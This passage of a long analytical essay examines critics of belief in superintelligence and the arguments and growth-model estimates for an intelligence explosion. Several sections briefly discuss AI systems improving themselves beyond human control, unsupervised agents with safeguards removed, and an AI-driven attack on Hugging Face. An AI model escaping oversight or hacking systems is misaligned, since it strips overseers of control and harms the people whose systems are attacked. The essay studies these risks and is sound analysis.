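But his talk begins with a story that makes the outside view look less safe. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. To an outsider, a group of extremely clever people discussing the end of the world in a remote compound would have looked very odd. But their worry was reasonable, and they settled it from the inside, by doing the calculation. Cegłowski said they could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws of intelligence, but this is a reason to be unsure about an intelligence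 explosion rather than to rule it out.

The outside view works better as advice about how much to trust your own conviction. It can justify refusing to let an argument you heard last week persuade you to give up your job or savings. It doesn't show that the argument is false, and a government with the time and money to check the details has less excuse for relying on the outside view.

Cegłowski thought the most harmful effect of the belief was "AI cosplay", in which people who expect a superintelligence begin to act as they imagine it would. Nick Bostrom's book lists six skills an AI would need to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Cegłowski said that believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through the same list. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor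 Y Combinator, who had assigned teams to reinvent cities and was working behind the scenes to influence the American election. Cegłowski compared such people to children in a tent who are scared of their own shadows.

One man's career can't show whether believing in superintelligence makes people grandiose or grandiose people like the idea. Silicon Valley had plenty of founders who wanted to remake the world and had no interest in AI.

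Cegłowski's point about data is easier to test. In 2016 the best way to improve AI was to give it more data, so anyone who wanted superintelligence had a reason to collect as much as possible about everybody. Google was putting microphones into people's homes at the time. But a company that sells advertising wants the data whether or not it believes in superintelligence, and Lanier's argument about translators has a similar problem. Cegłowski ended by worrying that an industry with immense power to watch and control people was run by leaders "distracted by a crazy idea". He compared them to atomic bomb designers so focused on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

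### Is it a religion?

Most of these critics compare the belief to a religion. Lanier talked of a priesthood, and Floridi talked of churches and dogmas. Cegłowski called it "Religion 2.0" and counted four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal, including bringing them back from other people's memories.

Scholars of religion had noticed the likeness earlier. An essay for the Social Science Research Council draws on Robert Geraci's 2008 paper "Apocalyptic AI", which compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of days. Both tell much the same story: the body is weak and will die, a time of upheaval is coming, and after it comes a paradise in which minds are free of their bodies.

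Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a narrower claim in their 2012 paper "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic". A fideistic belief is one held on faith, without enough argument or evidence. The three compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles, since both concern momentous events that nobody can now observe, and argued that believers in the singularity had neither a good enough proof nor good enough evidence. They objected to how people had come to believe in the singularity, but did not conclude that it won't happen.

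A belief's resemblance to a religious story can't show that the belief is false. Someone in a village might warn of a great flood, blame it on the greed of the people who cut down the forest, and tell everyone to change their ways and move to high ground. That warning would be very close to the story of Noah, but whether the village flooded would depend on how much it rained.

The resemblance can still be a reason for closer scrutiny. People want to live forever, so a theory that promises this will attract followers even if the evidence is poor, and their number and enthusiasm are weaker evidence that it is true. This counts against Kurzweil, who hopes to live forever and forecasts that he can. It counts less against Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill him and everyone else. Few people would choose that belief for comfort, but some may enjoy being among the few who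 can save the world, and Cegłowski complained of an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman.

None of this touches Good's argument, which one can examine without knowing anything about the people who like it.

Floridi's more serious complaint was that the belief is irrefutable. That complaint is fair when someone predicts a singularity without a date, or postpones the date whenever it comes near. It doesn't fairly describe Kurzweil, who published his dates, or a researcher who says what AI should be able to do by the end of next year.

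In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with links to the effective altruism movement, Ozy Brennan didn't find the comparison to religion very damaging. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan was happy to be in favour of religion.

Some believers make the same criticism of one another. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology," Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned against thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious" way. He thought the risks were serious, but he also thought that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. His critics still count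 him among the believers, and he may well be a poor judge of his own case, but his warning at least shows that someone can expect very powerful AI soon and consider the religious style a fault.

### Seven movements under one name

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the believers a new name, TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, Extropians and cosmists want to use technology to take people far beyond their present bodies and minds, and eventually into space. Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, try to reason more accurately. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future.

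Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. On the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, they introduce it as an attempt to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. The paper contains two independent arguments.

One is about engineering. The abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, contrasts systems built for specific applications with "undefined systems". Filled out with Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the argument is:

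1. Engineers can test properly whether a system is safe only if they know what people will use it for.
2. AGI is supposed to do everything, so it has no defined use.
3. Nobody can therefore test AGI properly for safety.
4. Companies that are trying to build AGI already sell products with no defined use.
5. These products are therefore unsafe now, whether or not AGI ever arrives.

The argument is weakest where it moves from incomplete testing to no proper testing. A hospital can't test a new doctor on every patient she will see, but it can find out a good deal about whether she is safe. Similarly, a company can check whether a general-purpose model will help someone make a virus, even if it can't check everything. The argument does show that no test could cover all the uses of such a system, and that anyone who says it is safe for everything is guessing. Believers who fear superintelligence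 say much the same. Yudkowsky and Gebru both think the companies should not be building it, though they have almost nothing else in common.

The paper also argues from history. Early transhumanists included leading eugenicists, such as Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres find the same discriminatory attitudes and obsession with IQ in the movement today. They infer that the wish to build a superior intelligence grew out of the wish to breed superior people. According to Jaiswal, they accept that people who work on AGI may not share these ideologies or even notice them.

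Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Whether machines can improve themselves doesn't depend on what Julian Huxley thought. The history matters more for judging whether to trust these particular people to decide what a better future for everyone would be.

Jaiswal also lists harms that Gebru and Torres think the race for AGI is already causing. Large models use a lot of energy and water. The companies building them exploit workers and deceive users, and they avoid blame by talking about their products as if they were people. They also call themselves AI safety organizations, which lets them present building AGI as a way to protect humanity from it.

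Torres drew the boldest conclusion. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), they argued that people who expect doom and people who want to accelerate AI development share a vision of trillions of happy descendants spread across the universe, and disagree only about whether AGI would deliver this future or destroy it. Torres granted that Microsoft and Google want profits, but thought the ideology was just as important. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), they wrote that the race for AGI was dangerous but that "the greatest underlying danger" was the rationalist and effective altruist movements that had started it. People worried about AGI had founded, funded and staffed the leading companies, and Torres compared them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain.

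In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) asked Torres why this set of ideas should be singled out when so many people believe strange things. Torres answered that, unlike most bizarre and dangerous ideologies, this one has power.

Brennan objected that Torres lumps together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths of people AI could have saved. Brennan agreed that they share some assumptions, such as that AI will be one of the most important technologies in history and that the future will soon become very strange. Republicans and Democrats also share a belief in elections, which would stand out to someone from a society without them. The label is useful for pointing out such assumptions to a newcomer, but it becomes misleading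 when Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists who worry about AI, for example, have no interest in transhumanism.

Brennan also thought that Torres and the longtermists disagreed mostly about a question of fact, whether AI might kill everyone soon, and very little about philosophy. If AI might kill everyone within thirty years, you don't need to care about trillions of future people to think this is important, because you and your children would be among the dead. If it won't, there are better things to worry about. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but criticizes Yudkowsky for advocating a treaty that countries might have to enforce with military strikes. Brennan couldn't see how anyone would enforce Torres's moratorium without some threat of force.

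I think Brennan is right about blame and Torres may still be right about history.

A campaigner who wants to close data centres and a company that builds them can expect the same future, but only the company is building anything. Torres replies that the companies exist because of the campaigners' own warnings. Records of who founded and funded what can support or count against this causal claim, but grouping them under one label can't.

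### From a joke to a threat

In *The Singularity Cult*, the science writer John Horgan (2025) described how he stopped laughing at the singularity, which in 2008 he had thought of as a harmless cult for people too clever to worship God. That year he was the token sceptic at the Singularity Summit, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of believers. He reminded them that science had made little headway against cancer or schizophrenia, and told them that he had once turned into a god-like cosmic computer during a drug trip and hadn't enjoyed it.

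Horgan said he changed his mind because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. ChatGPT convinced him that AI was going to transform the culture, whatever happened to the companies' share prices. And some of the richest men in the world now believed in some version of the singularity and had become close to Trump, who was cutting regulation of AI. Horgan didn't find the singularity itself any more likely than before.

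Horgan recommended *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. By Horgan's account, Becker asks whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonization are possible, and whether anyone should want them. Horgan took from the book that effective altruism and longtermism give intellectual cover to billionaires who want more money, territory and life, by letting them say they are acting for people who will live across the galaxy in a million years.

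In a talk at Horgan's university, Becker showed a clip of Altman saying that with a really powerful superintelligence, dealing with climate change "will not be particularly difficult". Horgan replied that the data centres needed to build it are making climate change worse now. Their argument is that someone who expects a machine to solve every problem will treat the damage done on the way as temporary. Treating it that way would be sound if the machine were very likely to arrive and to work. If it never arrives or doesn't work, nothing makes up for the damage. This objection therefore depends on how likely superintelligence is, much more than Lanier's point about responsibility does.

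### Doom trolling

In his June 2026 essay *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport criticized a style of publicity he called "doom trolling". His example was Anthropic's recent report "When AI builds itself", about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He compared it to an imaginary glossy report in which Ford warns that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and says it regrets this but can do nothing while less cautious car makers exist.

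Newport argued that if the companies really believe their products might wreck the economy or kill everyone, the only moral thing to do is to stop at once and use everything they have to stop the other companies. If they don't believe it, he argued, they are frightening millions of people to make a few shareholders richer. He thought continuing despite the belief was as monstrous as spreading the fear without it.

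The companies would say that Newport has left out a third possibility. Someone could believe that the danger is real, that others will build the technology anyway, and that it will be less dangerous if careful people are among the first to build it. Newport mocks this excuse in his story about Ford, but trucks are a poor comparison, because a fire in a rival's truck doesn't hurt Ford's customers, while a superintelligence that nobody can control endangers everybody, whoever builds it. Still, every company in a race can tell itself that it is the careful one, and at least some of them would be wrong.

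Newport wants the companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, explain what their tools are good for, and affirm that they don't intend to cause existential damage. One of his readers pointed out that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their product was dangerous and hid it. If a company kept building a product it believed was dangerous, following Newport's advice and no longer mentioning the danger would be worse than continuing to disclose it.

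In June, Newport left open whether the companies meant what they said. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned and two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him, Newport concluded that many of them did. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he tried to work out what they were afraid of. Most AI agents, he explained, are simple programs that prompt a language model for the next step, carry it out, and repeat. Millions of software developers use them without trouble. The dangerous ones have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, and few or no limits on what they may do, and they run for days with nobody watching.

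Newport argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on agents of this kind with almost no effect on their expected revenue. He suggested that they carry on because of an ideology of "technological salvation", a term he took from Becker, rather than for money. In his view, they think such agents are their best chance of creating a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it.

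He said he was guessing, and the guess depends on a doubtful premise. An agent that can work for days without supervision is worth far more to a customer than one that needs watching, so companies can make money from long, unsupervised runs even if there is little to be made from hacking tools. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written soon after, Newport acknowledged another financial motive. OpenAI was interested in selling shares to the public, and might have wanted a good score on the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But he said that the more he talked to people connected with the companies, the more he thought belief was behind the companies' most irresponsible behaviour. He didn't say who these people were or what they had told him.

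By this point the criticism had become personal. Lanier had thought many believers were great people under the influence of a bad idea, but Newport wrote that the companies' staff were "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably", and called for outside intervention.

### Can a fantasy be dangerous?

Newport says that superintelligence is a fairy tale and that the people pursuing it are dangerous. These claims can seem to conflict, since people trying to build something impossible might appear harmless.

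The two claims are consistent, because the attempt can do harm even if it fails. A mining company that is wrongly certain there is gold under a town can still dig until the houses fall down. It will probably dig further than a company looking for gravel would, because it expects a much bigger prize. Similarly, a company could release reckless AI agents in pursuit of a superintelligence that was never possible.

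This argument works only if the systems the company builds along the way are powerful enough to do damage. Newport accepts this, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Lanier and Dennett assume even less power, since a weak machine can do harm if people trust it too much.

Newport's argument depends on AI being good enough to break into other companies' computers but not good enough to set off an intelligence explosion. Those claims are consistent, but hacking is one of the six skills on Bostrom's list. Every time an AI agent does something alarming, it is evidence that the companies are reckless, but also some evidence against Newport's view that their goal is a fantasy.

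The charge of recklessness holds even if superintelligence is possible, because racing towards it without a plan for controlling it would be even worse. Coxon thinks so, and Newport quotes him accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". The two men agree about what the companies are doing and that it has to change, but disagree about whether the worst result would be a wave of hacking or human extinction.

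The charge of distraction is different. If superintelligence is coming soon and might kill everyone, thinking about it isn't a distraction, though people might still think about it too much. A critic who makes this charge has to show that the danger is remote, or at least that it gets more attention than it deserves.

Much of the argument is therefore about facts. Besides the questions of how likely an intelligence explosion is and who forecasts AI better, the charge rests on claims about what the belief has caused:

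- Talk of superintelligence reduces the attention, money or regulation that present harms get. It isn't enough that superintelligence gets a lot of attention, since without it that attention might have gone to something other than present harms.
- The leaders of AI companies take risks because of the belief that they would not have taken for profit, or out of fear of their rivals.
- The warnings of frightened believers drew people and money into building AI, and did more to speed the companies up than to make them careful.

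## How is an intelligence explosion supposed to happen?

I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

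The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the next improvement is 5%, the one after that is 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. The machines go on improving for ever, but none becomes even 22% more intelligent than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Good's conclusion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the machines have to wait for something they can't supply themselves. Later proponents of the argument have tried to show that the improvements would stay large and quick enough for an explosion.

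### From AI to AI+ to AI++

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, published a more careful version in 2010, in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument is:

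1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone can accept the whole argument and still expect nothing dramatic in her lifetime.

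He gave two main reasons to expect AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy it on a computer. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who do plan, should be able to produce it too.

Chalmers called the step from AI to AI+ the extension premise, and whether it holds depends on how people build the first AI. A method of making an intelligent being is extendible if its users can easily improve it and get something more intelligent as a result. Chalmers's example of a method that isn't extendible was having children, since better sex doesn't lead to cleverer babies. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might not be extendible either, since someone could do it without understanding how the brain works. Machine learning looks much more promising. Companies make better language models largely by using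 more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and there is no obvious reason this method would stop working at the level of the cleverest human.

The step from AI+ to AI++ applies Good's argument as many times as necessary. Chalmers made explicit its hidden assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this holds every time, the improvements don't shrink from, say, 10% to 5% to 2.5%. He thought this assumption was one of the best places for an opponent to attack the argument.

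A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. A war, another disaster, or a shortage of resources could do this. People or machines might also not want to continue, or might actively prevent others from continuing. Chalmers thought these motives were the most serious obstacle. He dealt separately with reasons the ability itself might be missing, for instance that there is little room for intelligence above the human level, or that no series of small improvements leads there.

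The argument is therefore about what will become possible, and it is a forecast only if nothing prevents the explosion. Someone who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence can accept every premise, because the ban is meant to be a defeater, something that stops the explosion from happening.

### Effort and resistance

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* deals with speed. Bostrom expressed it as a formula:

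rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it.

Suppose that after the crossover, optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence does, the two cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount each year, so there is no explosion. The doublings come faster and faster only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, or if optimisation power grows faster than intelligence.

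Bostrom gave several reasons why machine intelligence might be easy to improve around the human level. A single missing insight might be holding a system back, and finding it could take the system from well below human ability to well above it. A system that has just learned to read properly could absorb everything people have written. If the software arrives late, the world may already have enough computers to run a great many copies. For such reasons, he thought a transition lasting decades was less likely than a faster one.

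These are reasons to expect a burst of progress around the human level, but they don't show that recalcitrance would stay low once the system had read the existing text and used the available computing power. Bostrom also had no unit for measuring optimization power or recalcitrance.

### The growth model

Economists already had a model with measurable quantities. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain the growth of productivity in a whole economy, and researchers now apply it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a computer can do with it, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the model is:

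dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, doubling them helps less because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

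Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ · A^(−β). If R stays constant, this rate falls as A rises, so human researchers can keep it steady only if their numbers keep growing.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A gives:

dA/dt = A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

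The growth rate is now A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, because the additional AI researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty of finding ideas, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so growth accelerates when r exceeds 1. In Bostrom's terms, A^λ is the optimisation power and A^(β−1) is the recalcitrance.

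In two examples, λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If β is 0.8, r is 1.25, and each later doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If β is 1.25, r is 0.8, and each later doubling takes 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times as long as the one before.

| | r = 1.25 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 2 years |
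| Tenth doubling | 3½ months | 4 years 9 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 26 days | 27 years |
| Time for all twenty | 7.2 years | 164 years |

Twenty doublings make the software about a million times as efficient. With r at 1.25, the intervals shrink so quickly that even an infinite number of doublings would fit into 7.7 years. This can't happen, because r must fall below 1 as the software nears its physical limits. With r at 0.8, the software never stops improving, but it improves too slowly to count as an explosion.

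The two cases look similar at first. The second doubling takes ten and a half months in one and just over fourteen in the other, a difference that would be easy to miss if progress were at all uneven.

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress could accelerate from its current rate. They used averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier research, and assumed that better software currently halves the computing power needed for training every four and a half months. On these figures, each halving would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

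A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. Most versions of the model cap λ at 1. Doing that here, with the same r, only lengthens the wait from 17 months to about 23.

The calculation also starts from today's pace, though full automation might bring an immediate large jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that a model uses about half a million on a research task that would take a person a working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, one company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

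Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times as fast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) notes that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The growth model doesn't include these limits, so it is least reliable just after the workforce has suddenly grown.

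### Is r greater than 1?

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The model implies that this ratio equals r when both grow steadily. A field that doubles its effort every two years and its efficiency every year has an r of 2.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted these gains into savings in computing time and measured effort by the number of tests. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, and the true value could easily be above it.

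Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, also estimated r for four other kinds of software, including computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The median estimate was above 1 for all four. But Epoch had only one figure for the growth of efficiency in each, and it estimated effort from the number of people publishing papers. For the American economy as a whole, economists who simply compared the two growth rates got an r of about 0.3. Software research therefore seems unusually productive, though nobody knows whether it is productive enough for an intelligence explosion.

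*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the survey of methods behind these figures, warns that often none of the available measures of effort explains the data significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. Nobody believes that assumption, so the measures must be poor.

Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, and the only one whose whole 90% interval was above 1. Ho and Whitfill didn't put much trust in this result, because counting papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a feature of today's language models inspired by work on computer vision. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's computing spending and staff numbers. The growth rates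 they give imply an r of about 0.96, before any allowance for computing power as a bottleneck.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 across the fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software as a whole | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI software | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

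These central values are not fully independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), for example, draws heavily on Epoch AI's estimates and then adjusts them for kinds of progress that efficiency figures leave out.

Chan and colleagues think past estimates of r may be too high, because computing power was growing quickly over the same period and some software improvements only help on very large computers. But most estimates ignore improvements that companies make after the main stage of training, and including them would raise r.

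### More researchers or better ones

Good wrote about machines more intelligent than their designers, but in the growth model the machines only become more numerous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He suggests treating it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that were a better use of their time.

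Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows a problem with models that count only the number of researchers. In the standard model, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, however large the group.

Tadepalli's own model therefore has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI gets out of a given amount of computing on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but research still has to wait for humans to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less. An explosion needs both, and the slower of the two limits how fast it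 can go.

Unlike the simple growth model, this one always leaves some research tasks for humans, and its outcome depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. To estimate that speed, Tadepalli used time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months.

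The estimated returns were 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, but only 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then ran the model many times, drawing each input from its plausible range, and an explosion followed in 49% of the runs. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of them.

A result so close to even odds mostly reflects ignorance, which Tadepalli traces to the rate of efficiency progress. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies could narrow the range by releasing data they already have. This makes the belief in an explosion much easier to test than Good's original argument was.

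Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. By their estimate, progress would accelerate on its own if each extra point on an index combining many AI tests made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%. AI is already speeding up its own development, but not by enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They stress that their figures are rough and that the loop appears to be getting stronger.

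### Software, chip design and chip factories

Everything so far concerns software because believers expect an explosion to start there. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that AI might not need to build better chips, since better software can make it much more capable on existing ones. This answers sceptics, who often object that AI could not build better chips fast enough.

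*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this software loop from two others that involve hardware. The software loop requires AI that can do the research and engineering of a company like OpenAI. AI companies have good reason to automate this work first, because it all happens on computers and they have complete records of how their own staff do it.

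In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the intellectual work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds machines that TSMC uses. Better chips make AI more capable, which leads to better chips. Automating this work is harder, because specialists pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down, and researchers have to test their ideas in the physical world.

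The chip-production loop requires robots to mine the raw materials and to build and run the factories. The chips would then be used to train AI that designs better robots.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main delay each time round | About 3 months to train a new model | Many months to fit out factories and print new chips | Years to build a factory |
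| Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |
| Chance together with the faster loops | – | About 75% | About 90% |
| Room for improvement before physical limits | About 10 trillion times | A further million times | A further 100,000 times |

Davidson and colleagues estimated all these figures. The chances apply once AI has taken over the work in question, and they don't account for regulation or conflict, which Chalmers would have counted as defeaters.

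The slowest feedback loops are also the most likely to keep accelerating. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys, though the figure for intellectual work alone must be lower. A loop in which robots build more robots needs hardly any research to accelerate. If robots can build every part of a robot factory, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, and any improvement in their design makes the growth accelerate, provided raw materials don't run short.

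An r below 1 in software would therefore rule out only the most sudden kind of intelligence explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how the loops reinforce one another and an economic loop. In the economic loop, AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produced a mathematical singularity within six years.

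The three kinds would also look different from outside. A software explosion could take place inside the data centres of one company, most likely an American one, while the rest of the world carried on as usual. One that needed better chips would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well. One that needed robots to build the factories might give China and the Gulf states a large part, and the construction sites would be obvious to everyone.

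### How fast, and where it stops

A new AI model can't help build the next one until its training is finished, whereas in the growth model even the slightest improvement in software speeds up research immediately. Ord calls the time from one AI model to the next the "generation time", and shows that it determines whether growth can accelerate to infinity.

His example is a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years computers would be infinitely fast. But this works only if the AIs can eventually design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in a day, then in a second, then in a millionth of a second.

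If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit into four years. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite too. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely, which makes a literal singularity much harder to reach than it is in the growth model. According to Ord, even Kurzweil doubted that one would occur, because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

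An explosion in Good's sense doesn't have to reach infinity. Ord describes how one might go if each generation improved AI by a fixed proportion. While humans do the research, AI improves at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over the research, generations become shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles at a new exponential rate, which may be far higher than the old one. Growth then levels off as AI approaches some limit. That limit could be far below the highest possible intelligence, either because neural networks or silicon chips can do no better, or because there is too little data on subjects where answers are hard to check.

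On this account the acceleration is temporary, and its importance depends on how much AI progress occurs before it ends. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

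## Do the main objections to an intelligence explosion succeed?

All these estimates assume that AI has a level of ability that can keep rising. In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that this is a myth. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium, lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI: that AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, that it will have a general-purpose intelligence like ours, that silicon can hold human intelligence, that intelligence has no limit, and that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. Kelly found no evidence for any of them.

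### Is intelligence one thing?

Kelly mainly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on a single scale. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator beats everybody at arithmetic. Kelly expected AI progress to produce many strange new kinds of mind, none of them simply smarter than us. Cegłowski had made a similar complaint in Idle Words the year before. He pointed out that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of people or the ability to predict the future. He added that we don't know whether it is a quantity anyone can maximize.

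An intelligence explosion requires only that the ability to do AI research keep growing, so intelligence doesn't have to be measurable on a single scale. Chalmers noted that his argument would work equally well with another capacity in place of intelligence. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one "capable of creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", which is the machine Good described.

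The objection is stronger against the idea that an explosion would lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. AI might become extraordinarily good at coding and many parts of mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but improve only slowly at work where success is hard to measure. They think some of the narrow progress could spill over, for example if a system optimized for benchmark scores discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, but it might not.

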